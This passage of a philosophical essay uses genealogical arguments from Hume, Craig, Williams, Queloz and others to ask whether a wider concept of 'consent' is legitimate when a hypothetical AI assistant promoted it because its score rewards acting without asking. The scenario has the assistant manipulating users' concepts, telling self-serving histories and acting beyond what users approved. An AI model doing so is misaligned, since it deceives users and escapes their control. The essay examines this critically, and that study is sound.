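Hume's answer to the first question is self-interest. People care most about themselves, then about their relatives and friends, and least about strangers. Their possessions are scarce, easy to take and, unlike good health, as useful to a thief as to their owner. Everyone therefore risks losing what they have, until they notice that each of them would do better to leave other people's things alone, provided the others do the same. They can do this without promising anything, like the two men in Hume's example who row a boat together.

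Hume argues that justice depends on this problem by imagining a world without it. If everything were as plentiful as air and water, or if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, rules of property would be useless and nobody would have thought of them.

On Hume's account, self-interest led people to set up the rules of justice, but sympathy with the public interest leads them to approve of those rules. In a large society, people often lose sight of the harm they do by breaking the rules, but they still notice when somebody cheats them, and they sympathise with the victim when somebody cheats a stranger. Someone who learns this history of justice has little reason to stop approving of it. She still needs her possessions to be secure, and her sympathy for victims of theft never depended on believing that the first property owners had noble motives.

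Hume also accepts that politicians encouraged respect for justice "in order to govern men more easily". They were an interested party with a large audience, much like the assistant. He doesn't think this discredits justice, because politicians could only build on feelings that people already had. If people had no moral feelings, words like "honourable" would mean nothing to them.

A concept's origin in self-interest is therefore not enough to discredit it. But the assistant's case differs from Hume's in two ways. First, Hume describes self-interest producing a rule that restrains self-interest, whereas the assistant's incentive favours loosening a rule that restrains the assistant. Second, the assistant is suspected of stretching the idea of consent to cover 30 more tasks, not of inventing it. Hume's defence of justice as a whole doesn't protect every extension of justice, and he says that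 politicians can extend people's natural feelings beyond their original bounds and can sometimes produce approval of a particular action without any help from nature.

### Craig on knowledge

Edward Craig asked in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) what people need the concept of knowledge for. Kusch and McKenna explain in *The genealogical method in epistemology* (2018) that his answer has two stages.

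Craig begins by imagining a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is approaching may have to ask a person at the top of a tree. The inquirer has to tell good informants from bad ones, so it helps to have a concept for the good ones, whom Craig calls *protoknowers*. A typical protoknower is honest, likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purposes, able to convince the inquirer, available here and now, understandable, and recognisable as a good informant. These are not strict requirements, and the concept is still useful when some are missing.

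We say that people know things even when we can't ask them, so a protoknower isn't quite a knower. Craig uses a second stage to explain how the concept of a protoknower could have developed into the concept of a knower. People start to recommend informants to others, who may have more at stake. An informant they could recommend to anybody would have to be very reliable and not merely lucky. People who work in groups also stop caring whether each of them can reach the informant, as long as one of them can. The concept therefore comes to depend less on the needs of whoever is asking.

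Craig tests the story by checking whether it predicts features of knowledge that philosophers have noticed, such as the importance of reliable methods and the way standards vary with context. He doesn't claim that it describes actual prehistory. People are still in the position of his imaginary community whenever they need information they can't get themselves, and the concept of knowledge still helps them find someone to ask. Learning this genealogy therefore gives them a reason to keep the concept.

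Other philosophers have proposed different functions for the concept, such as signalling that an inquiry can stop. Kusch and McKenna reply that a concept can have several functions. They also distinguish what a thing is for from what it happens to do. A screwdriver can serve as a murder weapon, but its shape comes from the need to turn screws.

### Williams on truthfulness

Bernard Williams used a similar method in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) to defend the value of truth. Nobody can be everywhere, so people need to pool information. This works only if they take care to form true beliefs and say what they believe. Williams calls these dispositions Accuracy and Sincerity.

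Queloz, in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, explains why people need to value telling the truth for more than its usefulness. My telling the truth is mostly useful to other people. If we all valued it only as a means, each of us would lie whenever we could gain by it without damaging the general practice. People can rely on one another's information only if most of them think that telling the truth is good in itself. Valuing truth for its own sake therefore meets a practical need, but only if people don't treat it merely as a way to meet that need. Someone can learn all this and still value truth for its own sake, because the genealogy explains why a community does well to encourage that attitude.

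The narrow reading of "consent" may have a genealogy of the same kind. Asking people first protects them from bad guesses, but an assistant that asked only when it was unsure would never ask about the tasks it was wrongly sure of. The requirement to ask protects people better if those who act for them follow it even when they feel certain. This doesn't prove that the narrow reading is best, since answering requests for consent takes time, but it suggests that valuing being asked for its own sake isn't just sentimental.

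### Who the genealogy is for

In all three cases, the people who use the concept share the need that explains it, the concept still meets that need, and learning the history doesn't make them less willing to use it. When a genealogy discredits a concept, at least one of these conditions usually fails. For example, people largely no longer need honour to deter thieves, and the concept of chastity may mainly serve men at women's expense.

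Queloz argues that a genealogy can vindicate a concept only for a particular audience. In his three-part model, a genealogy relates a concept to its origin for an audience. The audience brings its own values, so the genealogy supports only a conditional conclusion: if you care about the need a concept serves, you should care about the concept.

The audience also has expectations about where the concept should come from. Someone who thinks that the value of truth must come from a realm beyond human needs will find Williams's story discrediting, however useful truthfulness is. Queloz considers such expectations unreasonable because no value with a natural history could meet them. Anyone who insists on them will end up rejecting every value.

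Suppose two users each get 200 requests a day and both want fewer. The first expects a concept of consent only to be useful, while the second also expects it to come from the people who give consent rather than from whoever needs to obtain it. If they learn that the assistant promoted the wider concept because of its score, the history may still vindicate the concept for the first user but discredit it for the second. The second user's expectation isn't unrealistic in Queloz's sense, because plenty of concepts could meet it. For instance, users could work out for themselves what a standing permission should cover.

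A genealogy can also neither vindicate nor debunk a concept. Queloz calls a practice *rationally contingent* to the extent that its history gives no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. For example, if people had picked up the wider sense of "consent" from a popular television series, that would be no reason to keep or drop it.

### Could the wider concept of consent pass?

Users need fewer permission requests that they approve without reading. The assistant needs more permitted tasks, at least in the loose sense that its score depends on them. The wider concept serves both needs when it permits the 30 tasks that users would have agreed to, so the benefit to users doesn't show which need explains the concept.

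In other cases, the two needs differ. Only the assistant would gain from counting the last 10 tasks, which users would refuse. If the assistant stopped proposing tasks that hardly matter, users would get fewer requests but the assistant's score would fall.

Queloz sets out vindicatory arguments in steps. Applied to consent, they would go roughly like this:

1. In a simple community, people do things for one another, and constant requests for permission are tiresome.
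2. They need a way to get things done with fewer requests.
3. They could meet this need by treating what somebody would have agreed to as agreed.
4. This practice could grow out of abilities they already have. A woman borrows her sister's umbrella, for example, because she knows her sister would say yes.
5. Our situation is similar enough for the practice to do the same for us.
6. So the best explanation of why we have the practice is that it meets this need, and we have some reason to continue it.

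Queloz calls the comparison with our own situation the "soft underbelly" of such arguments, and the comparison is weak here. The sisters have known each other for years, and the umbrella's owner will notice it is missing and can complain that evening. But the assistant may know its user mainly from her calendar and emails, and she may never find out what it did.

A rival explanation is that the concept survives because the assistant keeps promoting it. Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, sides with the social theorist Jon Elster, who complained that some Marxist explanations assumed that a practice exists because it benefits somebody. Elster wanted evidence of the mechanism by which the benefit sustains the practice. Hume's thought experiment about plenty suggests looking for such a mechanism by removing each need and seeing whether people keep the concept.

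Suppose 70% of users in each of four similar groups use "consent" in the wider sense. In two groups, researchers remove the assistant's gain from the wider meaning. In two groups, one of which overlaps with these, they use standing permissions to cut the number of requests from 200 a day to 4. A year later, the share of users who still use the wider sense might look like one of these columns:

| Group | If users' need sustains the concept | If the assistant's gain sustains it |
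|---|---|---|
| Many requests, assistant gains | 70% | 70% |
| Many requests, gain removed | 66% | 35% |
| Few requests, assistant gains | 30% | 66% |
| Few requests, gain removed | 27% | 30% |

Real results would probably be less clear, because both needs could matter and habit could sustain a usage after either need disappeared. If all four groups stayed near 70%, habit would be the most likely explanation, and the concept would look rationally contingent.

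The shape of a concept is also evidence of why it developed, as it is with the screwdriver. If the wider sense of "consent" developed because users needed it, it should cover tasks where people approve requests without reading them, but not tasks where they do read them, such as large payments. If it covers large payments too, the assistant's gain is a better explanation. Researchers could also check whether people use the wider sense when they talk about human assistants, who gain nothing from it.

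Even if the wider concept did well on all of these tests, the vindication would be modest. It would show that the concept meets a need users have, but standing permissions might meet that need better.

### Can an imaginary history prove anything?

Craig and Williams describe imaginary communities, and Smyth argues that we can learn little about the real world from stories of this kind. His first example is hunting. People in a simple society hunt because they need food and have no other reliable source. We also need food, and most of us live within half a day's walk of some animals. But any two situations look alike if we describe them generally enough, so these similarities don't show that hunting in modern societies exists to feed us.

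Queloz had replied to an earlier version of this objection that such genealogies start from needs so basic that any human society will have them. Smyth answers that the comparison must also include whatever made the practice likely to develop. For hunting, this includes the risk of starving without it, and for the sisters, presumably, the fact that the umbrella's owner would notice.

Smyth also shows how easily this method can vindicate something terrible. He imagines about two hundred elves with skin of five different colours, who take turns at every job and so never become good at any of them. Then they decide that green elves will hunt and fish, red elves will raise children, and so on. Soon they are far better off. Modern societies also need to divide labour, and skin colour is correlated with occupation in them too. Following Queloz's steps, we could conclude that racial concepts exist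 to organise labour and that we should be thankful for them. Smyth calls this conclusion silly and offensive. We know it is wrong because of real historical work, such as Charles Mills's argument that racial concepts became prominent because they rationalised colonial domination and the slave trade.

An imaginary history can also leave out the people whom a practice harms. In Hume's story, everyone gains from secure property. But where the law allows slavery, some people are property, and Smyth argues that they would be better off with no such institution. Queloz's three-part model can accommodate this, because an enslaved person is an audience whose needs the practice frustrates, but one has to study the actual society to learn that such people exist. Similarly, the wider concept of consent might suit most users but fail those with unusual preferences, whose answers the assistant is bad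 at guessing.

Smyth concludes that once we have checked all this, we no longer need the imaginary version and might as well study the real history from the start. Kusch and McKenna compare Craig's story to a scientific model, which can be informative even though it simplifies. Smyth replies that astronomers can treat planets as perfect spheres because they know from the laws of physics that the simplification won't matter, but nobody has similar laws for societies.

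The objection may apply less to Hume. A reviewer of Queloz's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads Hume's account, which starts with families, as a conjecture about what really happened, not as an imaginary story. Hume does call the state of nature a "philosophical fiction", but the reviewer thinks he means Hobbes's war of all against all.

Smyth seems largely right about the consent case. The change is recent and the assistant's conversations leave records, so we don't need to rely on an invented community. Imagining one can still help us form hypotheses. The umbrella story, for instance, suggests finding out how often users notice what the assistant has done, but we can only learn that from evidence about actual users.

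### A flattering history from the assistant

Suppose a user asks the assistant why people now count hypothetical agreement as consent. It replies that people were tired of approving requests they never read, so they sensibly began to count the answers they would have given as consent. This vindicatory genealogy is attractive because the user has the same need it describes.

The story may be true, but the assistant could have told it whatever had happened. If the assistant had gained from the narrow reading, it could have told an equally attractive story about people who learned to protect themselves from other people's guesses. Smyth's elves show how easy such stories are to invent. The story should therefore barely change the user's mind, just like an argument that the assistant selected from ten searches. She would learn more from data on whether busy users adopted the wider sense first,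 as the story implies.

The assistant needn't intend to deceive anyone. On Mills's account, nobody invented a theory of race to feel better about slavery. Similarly, training might reward an assistant for telling histories that users like, and those histories will tend to present a concept as the users' own achievement.

Telling such a story also gives critics something new to attack. Queloz points out that some practices derive their authority from an account of their own origins. Catholic clergy, for example, trace their spiritual authority back to the Apostles through an unbroken line of bishops. If such an account turns out to be false, the practice loses that authority. An assistant that merely calls the wider concept convenient makes no claim about the past. If it says that users chose the concept themselves, critics might be able to refute it with its logs, for instance by finding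 that the assistant used the wider sense in two million conversations before any user did. A user who had accepted the concept because she believed people like her had chosen it would lose that reason, though she might still find it convenient.

### Useful but wrong

Another objection is that being useful doesn't make something correct. For example, a runner may run faster because she wrongly believes she is about to win.

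Queloz can accept this, because he thinks vindicatory genealogies give us reasons to *use* a concept, but not reasons to believe any particular claim that contains it. Craig's story may show that we need the concept of knowledge, but it doesn't show whether your doctor knows what is wrong with you. Williams's story doesn't show whether you should be truthful on a particular occasion. Queloz also allows that a practice can meet a basic need and still do a great deal of harm.

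Usefulness bears more directly on the revision claim, which is about what a community ought to adopt. But people who use the wider concept also assume that hypothetical agreement gives permission, and the convenience of that assumption doesn't make it true. Suppose a landlord and his tenants all find it convenient for him to enter their flats whenever they would probably agree to it. A tenant who comes home to find him in her kitchen may still have a legitimate complaint, even if she would have said yes.

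A follower of Hume could reply that permission is a human convention, just as property is. Hume holds that property did not exist before the convention, so the convention had no earlier facts about property to get right. If permission is similar, a convention about it can be more or less useful but cannot otherwise be mistaken.

Even this reply doesn't make the wider concept easy to vindicate. Hume claims that every individual gains on balance from the system of justice, although single acts of justice, such as returning a fortune to a miser, can do harm. A defender of the wider concept would have to make the same claim about everyone it affects, including the pensioner who gets four requests a day and never minded them.

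### Doing without a vindicatory history

Perhaps people can keep a concept without any vindicatory history. Williams defends this view for moral and political outlooks in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, though he uses "vindicatory" in a stricter sense. For him, the explanation of a change is vindicatory only if people who held the earlier outlook and people who hold the later one both have reason to see the change as an improvement. Scientific changes often pass this test, because the new theory typically explains the evidence that supported the old one. Williams doubts that the rise of liberalism passes it. He says liberals didn't necessarily win by argument, because defenders of the old hierarchies didn't share the ideas of freedom and reason that liberals appealed to.

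The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that people who realise liberalism has no vindicatory history should respond with irony. They can go on acting as liberals, but when they reflect, they should see themselves as people who merely happen to have liberal commitments. Williams replies that this solves a problem we don't have. He thinks the lack of a vindicatory history is disappointing only if we believe we ought to have chosen our outlook from a standpoint outside history, which nobody can do. The history that produced liberalism also produced us, so liberalism is no less ours for being contingent. Williams doesn't claim, as someone who appeals to genealogical luck would, that history happened to lead us to the right answer.

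A young man who grew up with the assistant might likewise say that the wider concept of consent is his because the same history shaped them both. This is a good reply if the objection is only that he could easily have learned a different concept. It is less convincing if the objection is that the assistant taught him this one because of its score.

Williams is also thinking mainly of convictions so basic that we have nothing deeper to justify them with, such as the conviction that every human being deserves equal consideration. But the young man can argue for or against the wider concept of consent using things he already cares about, such as saving people trouble and respecting their wishes. He can therefore ask whether it was an improvement without needing a view from outside history.

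In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan argues that Williams holds ethics to a higher standard than science. He counts a scientific theory as vindicated if believers in its close predecessor would have reason to prefer it, and he ignores religious outlooks whose followers would not. But he counts it against liberalism that defenders of the old hierarchies would not have reason to prefer it. Srinivasan thinks some ethical changes would also meet the standard he uses for science, such as the change from a liberalism that supported empire to one that opposes it.

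The change in "consent" could conceivably pass by that standard too. People who use the narrow concept and people who use the wider one both want fewer empty requests, and neither group wants an assistant to do things its user would refuse. Unlike liberals and their opponents, they share aims, so they could have a real argument about which concept serves those aims better. They might instead agree on standing permissions.

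## By whose standards can the change be judged after it has happened?

People who use the narrow concept of consent can argue with people who use the wider one only while both groups exist. Suppose that twenty years after the change, nearly everyone has grown up with the wider concept. The assistant does 30 of its 100 possible tasks without permission under the old concept. It has permission for all 30 under the new one, and it was a mistake to waste people's time by asking about them. Both judgments are correct applications of their respective concepts.

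Williams noticed the same difficulty in judgements about the hierarchical societies that came before liberalism. In the essay that Srinivasan criticises, he argues that liberals can call those societies wrong but add little by doing so, because the old outlook fails only by arguments whose point is that such outlooks should fail. He wonders whether "a tune as thin as this is worth whistling at all". Srinivasan is less dismissive, since she thinks science is in the same position. If she is right, judgements of this kind may be the only ones we can make.

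People can check the factual parts of the dispute about consent whichever concept they use. It is harder to settle how much being asked matters when you would have said yes, because people who grew up being asked may care about it and others may find it baffling.

Even if a survey found that 85% of people now approve of the wider concept of consent, that wouldn't settle the matter. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decision systems, argues that theorists often confuse public acceptance of such systems with legitimacy, which concerns why those in control are entitled to make the decisions. Consent gives us another reason to distinguish acceptance from legitimacy, because the assistant may have caused people to accept the change.

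### Approval that the assistant produced

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, has a principle for such cases. He argues that a legitimate state differs from one group of people terrorising another in that it must offer a justification to everyone it claims authority over, and its power to coerce them can't be that justification. But a state can also drill people into accepting its rule. He therefore adds what he calls the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

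The assistant has no police, but it can act on users' calendars and accounts, and the wider concept gives it more freedom to do so. An earlier version of the principle, in the chapter *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique* of *Truth and Truthfulness*, fits the assistant better because Williams counts persuasion there as a kind of power. This makes the principle harder to state, since all teaching then involves power. Children often go to school only because they have to, and Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". So he proposes testing a belief by asking whether people would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

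Most of what children learn at school passes. Teachers would have no obvious reason to teach geography unless it was probably true, and the lessons also suggest other ways to find out. Williams contrasts this with a society in which a privileged group teaches everyone else that its privileges are just. He describes how the others might come to see through the teaching, and roughly the same steps apply to consent:

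1. Users believe that the assistant may do whatever they would have agreed to.
2. They believe this only because the assistant taught them to.
3. The assistant is in a position to say when it has permission only if that belief is right. On the narrow reading, the user's own answer decides.
4. The assistant's payoff explains why it taught them this, and would do so even if the belief were wrong.

Someone who gets this far has no reason to accept the belief on the assistant's word. Williams goes further with the privileged group, arguing that once its story has lost its authority, all that remains is that some people have power over others and benefit from it, so the others can conclude that the arrangement is unjust. This conclusion is harder to apply to the assistant, because many users also gain from the wider concept. Williams also has in mind people whose *only* reason for a belief is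 that somebody's power led them to it, whereas a user who has read independent research on unread requests has another reason.

*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) argues that the principle detects circular reasoning, which is not always a sign of domination. People reason in a circle when they trust the powerful only because the powerful taught them to. But people's acceptance can depend on a state's power even if the state never uses that power on them. For example, citizens may accept a state's justification because they identify with its rulers, and identify with the rulers because of how the state treats another group. Aytac thinks these citizens are biased but not dominated.

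Something similar could happen to a man who has never used the assistant but picks up the wider concept from colleagues who have. Nobody has manipulated him, but if his colleagues talk that way only because of the assistant's advocacy, his agreement is no extra evidence that the change was good. Aytac also holds that domination by a state must be traceable to its rulers' intentions. If the same is true of AIs, an assistant with a trained habit of advocacy might not dominate anyone, but its users' acceptance of the change could still fail Williams's test.

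### What would people have accepted otherwise?

Williams admits it is hard to decide what a power has "produced". The answer depends partly on what we compare the present with. In the invented trial of three communities, 60% of people with the original assistant ended up using the wider sense of "consent". The incentive accounted for a quarter of those users, and the assistant as a whole for a third.

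If those users all voted for the wider sense, it would win with 60%, but it would lose its majority if we discounted either group. Since nobody could say which individuals belonged to that quarter or third, the principle can discredit a vote without giving any particular voter a reason to change her mind.

Williams's test depends on what people would think if they understood the history of their belief, and they have to judge that history by some standard. If they rely on all their present beliefs, he says, almost anything will pass. A young man who thinks that rules exist to save time can learn all about the assistant's payoff and reply that the wider concept does save time. If we instead judge the belief from entirely outside his society, the test adds little, because an outsider could have rejected the belief without asking where it came from.

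The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed comparing people's actual beliefs with what they would accept in an ideal discussion, free of improper power. Williams replies that we can't say in advance which kinds of power are improper in all discussions, since even a good argument has power over people. He instead imagines people starting from what they now believe and questioning it step by step.

The young man may still have some convictions that the assistant didn't influence. Suppose a colleague adds the young man's name to a petition without asking him, though he would have been glad to sign it. If this annoys him, he has a reason of his own to wonder why the assistant should be allowed to do the same sort of thing. If it doesn't, perhaps because the assistant has also shaped his sense of what counts as a good reason, his belief passes the test. Someone who remembers being asked may think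 the young man has lost something, but would have trouble proving it to him.

### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann tries to avoid choosing between the old standards and the new ones by judging only how the change happens. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann's series of posts on AI and human values, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how far people determined the change themselves and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

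Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that the jazz-loving friend who took him hears something he doesn't. He spends weeks listening attentively, though he could stop at any time, and eventually enjoys jazz as much as she does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley videos about its joys, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

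Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, although both end up loving the same music. Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either. The company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and recommendation systems can encourage compulsive use.

Most of the assistant's users resemble Finley, in that they came across the wider concept while using a system whose training favoured it. A user who thought about the argument for a week before accepting it is closer to Daniel, though unlike him, she didn't start out suspecting that she was missing something.

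A change in a word's meaning is harder to reverse than a change in taste. Finley can stop watching the videos, but a user can't restore the old meaning of "consent" on her own, even if she can choose a setting that makes the assistant always ask. The setting is also of little use to people who can't see why anyone would want it. If only 5 of 1,000 users choose it, the others may be content or may never have known anything else. A developer could learn more by inviting 200 of the others to try it for a month and then decide whether to keep it.

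Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point. Legitimacy may come in degrees, and the account still has to address parenting and education. Those cases matter for the young man, who learned the wider concept as a child and had no earlier view from which to choose it. The criterion can also rule out changes with good results. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, but thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

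A good motive would not excuse the assistant from consulting people. In *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, Kitsik considers people who reshape others' concepts to improve their thinking. If they do this without openly persuading or informing the people affected, those people could reasonably complain that someone has violated their sovereignty over their own beliefs. By this standard, even an assistant whose only aim was to spare its users trouble should have argued for the wider concept instead of quietly repeating it.

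### Reasons the users already had

A process can be free and reversible and still lead to a concept that people had little reason to want. Smyth, in *The New Philosopher-Kings*, therefore ties the right to change a concept to the reasons of the people who use it. He argues against philosophers who judge concepts only by their overall effects. He says that someone who would rather keep her own heart than exchange it for a more efficient mechanical one is not necessarily making a mistake, and that people can have similar reasons to keep a concept. Some concepts, such as "gay" and "Black", are part of how people understand themselves.

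According to Smyth, anyone who tries to change a shared concept needs authority over the people who use it. This requires being able to tell a truthful story that connects the changer's aims and methods to strong practical reasons those people already have. Most reflective and well-informed users must have such reasons, but the reasons needn't be decisive, and no individual has a veto.

Smyth thinks that extending "marriage" to same-sex couples passes. Many opponents identified strongly with the old concept, but he argues that their opposition normally depended on bias or factual mistakes, such as the belief that homosexuality is a choice. He doubts that Sally Haslanger's proposal would pass. She suggested using racial terms for groups that society subordinates or privileges because of their presumed ancestry, with the eventual aim of a society without races. But many Black people also find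 joy, pride and community in being Black, and Smyth sees no good case for calling those attachments a prejudice.

This suggests that the change should be judged by the standards of the people who were using the concept when it began to change, corrected for obvious bias and factual error. Later approval can't give the change authority it lacked at the time. Busy users had a reason to want fewer requests, so some change to "consent" might have met those standards. But the assistant's own account would probably have failed, because it left out that the wider concept raised the assistant's score. A users' association with nothing to gain could have made the same proposal truthfully.

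Smyth acknowledges that his condition is a form of hypothetical consent. It concerns what people would have reason to endorse, whether or not they endorse it. A defender of the wider concept could therefore say that the assistant's critics object to hypothetical consent while relying on it themselves. The critics can reply that nobody could get millions of speakers to agree explicitly to a new meaning, whereas the assistant can ask its user whether to move a meeting.

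Correcting for bias is a bigger problem. Before the change, caring about being asked for its own sake looked like a reason, but afterwards it may look like sentimentality that a reflective person would get over. Smyth leaves open how far to idealise people's views. If we correct only factual mistakes, the old users' attachment to being asked survives, but if we also correct everything that now looks like a bias, we end up judging the change by the new standards.

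### The old concept has a history too

Defenders of the wider concept can also object that the narrow one has suspect origins too. Natural selection may have made people resent losing control of their affairs. Companies may have favoured signatures and ticked boxes because they can produce them in court. If MacKinnon is right about the law of rape, power has also shaped the idea of consent. If the wider concept's origin discredits it, it is unclear why the narrow concept's origin does not.

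Dale and Saad describe how an AI might come to make this sort of argument. They think AIs will probably need to respond to some evolutionary debunking arguments to have the right values. Such arguments may, for example, discredit people's tendency to favour their own group. But an AI that learns to ask where values come from can ask the same about its own. It will find that they came from people, who are products of evolution and often influence one another in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare this AI to a child who rejects her religious upbringing after deciding that her parents influenced her unduly. Likewise, an assistant accused of getting its reading of "consent" from its incentives could ask where its accusers got their reading.

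The assistant would gain if people accepted this argument. Dale and Saad warn that an AI might seek out the debunking arguments most likely to change its values in ways it would prefer. An assistant could similarly debunk the narrow concept and never mention the history of the wider one. People should then trust its argument less, just as they should any other argument selected by a source that stands to gain, but it might still be right.

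Whether it is right depends on how much each history explains. Every concept has a history, so an argument that discredited all concepts with histories would also discredit the ones it relies on. Dale and Saad also distinguish between debunking arguments that show our values to be far from the truth and those that show them to be slightly off. Evolution might explain why people like to control their own affairs, but it hardly explains why a nod should count as consent when a well-founded guess should not. Doctors and patients, or landlords and tenants, have also had opposing interests in what consent requires, whereas the assistant pushed in only one direction.

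Suppose that, given two readings of a word, the older process favours the better one 60% of the time, while the assistant's advocacy does no better than chance. If we knew only the two histories, we should be 60% confident that the narrow reading, which the older process favoured, is better. If the older process also did no better than chance, we should be 50% confident, and the histories would favour neither reading. On these figures, then, the difference between the histories favours the narrow reading only slightly.

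### Compared with what?

If both histories are suspect, someone might propose comparing the wider concept with having no concept of consent at all. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) treats the central question about a concept as whether things would go better if people used a different one. He also notes that abandoning a concept closes off a whole pattern of reasoning. Without any concept of consent, users couldn't complain that the assistant had acted without theirs.

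The comparison makes a large difference. On the earlier figures, the assistant counts 36 unapproved tasks as agreed to, 6 of them wrongly, and standing permissions would cover 25 of the other 30:

| Arrangement | Tasks the assistant may do | Unwanted tasks among them | Wanted tasks it must still ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept of consent | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Wider concept | 96 | 6 | 0 |
| Narrow concept with standing permissions | 85 | 0 | 5 |
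| Narrow concept alone | 60 | 0 | 30 |

The wider concept of consent protects the user from 4 unwanted tasks compared with having no concept, but exposes her to 6 compared with the narrow concept. Almost any restriction on the assistant would look good compared with none. That comparison would make sense for a concept that people could simply drop, as chemists dropped phlogiston, but people who stopped using the wider concept of consent would need another in its place. They should therefore compare it with the narrow concept and with standing permissions.

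### Deciding while both are in doubt

People have to go on using some concept of consent while they are unsure which is best. Dale and Saad consider a similar choice about AIs, and think it is better for an AI to change its values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much. They reason that a wrong response could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who must avoid fatal mistakes but only needs to overcome other mistakes eventually. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed.

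This doesn't mean that communities should always keep the concepts they have. Dale and Saad's proposal assumes that waiting is safe, and they accept that it isn't in combat or on a highway. It also isn't safe in an emergency ward, where an unconscious patient can't say yes. Twenty years after the change, the wider concept is the status quo, so a rule against changing concepts would protect the one that the assistant promoted. Ammann's warning about preventing legitimate change also applies, because an AI that held people forever to today's meaning of "consent" would be interfering too.

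A better reason for caution is that mistakes are easier to discover under the narrow reading. If the assistant asks about all 36 tasks, it learns that it was wrong about 6. If it goes ahead without asking, it learns only of the mistakes that the user notices and complains about, perhaps 2. The narrow reading therefore produces evidence that could later justify widening it, while the wider reading makes its own mistakes harder to detect. This favours the narrow reading where mistakes are hard to notice or undo, whichever reading came first. The reason is much weaker for calendar entries, where users soon notice a mistake and can easily correct it.
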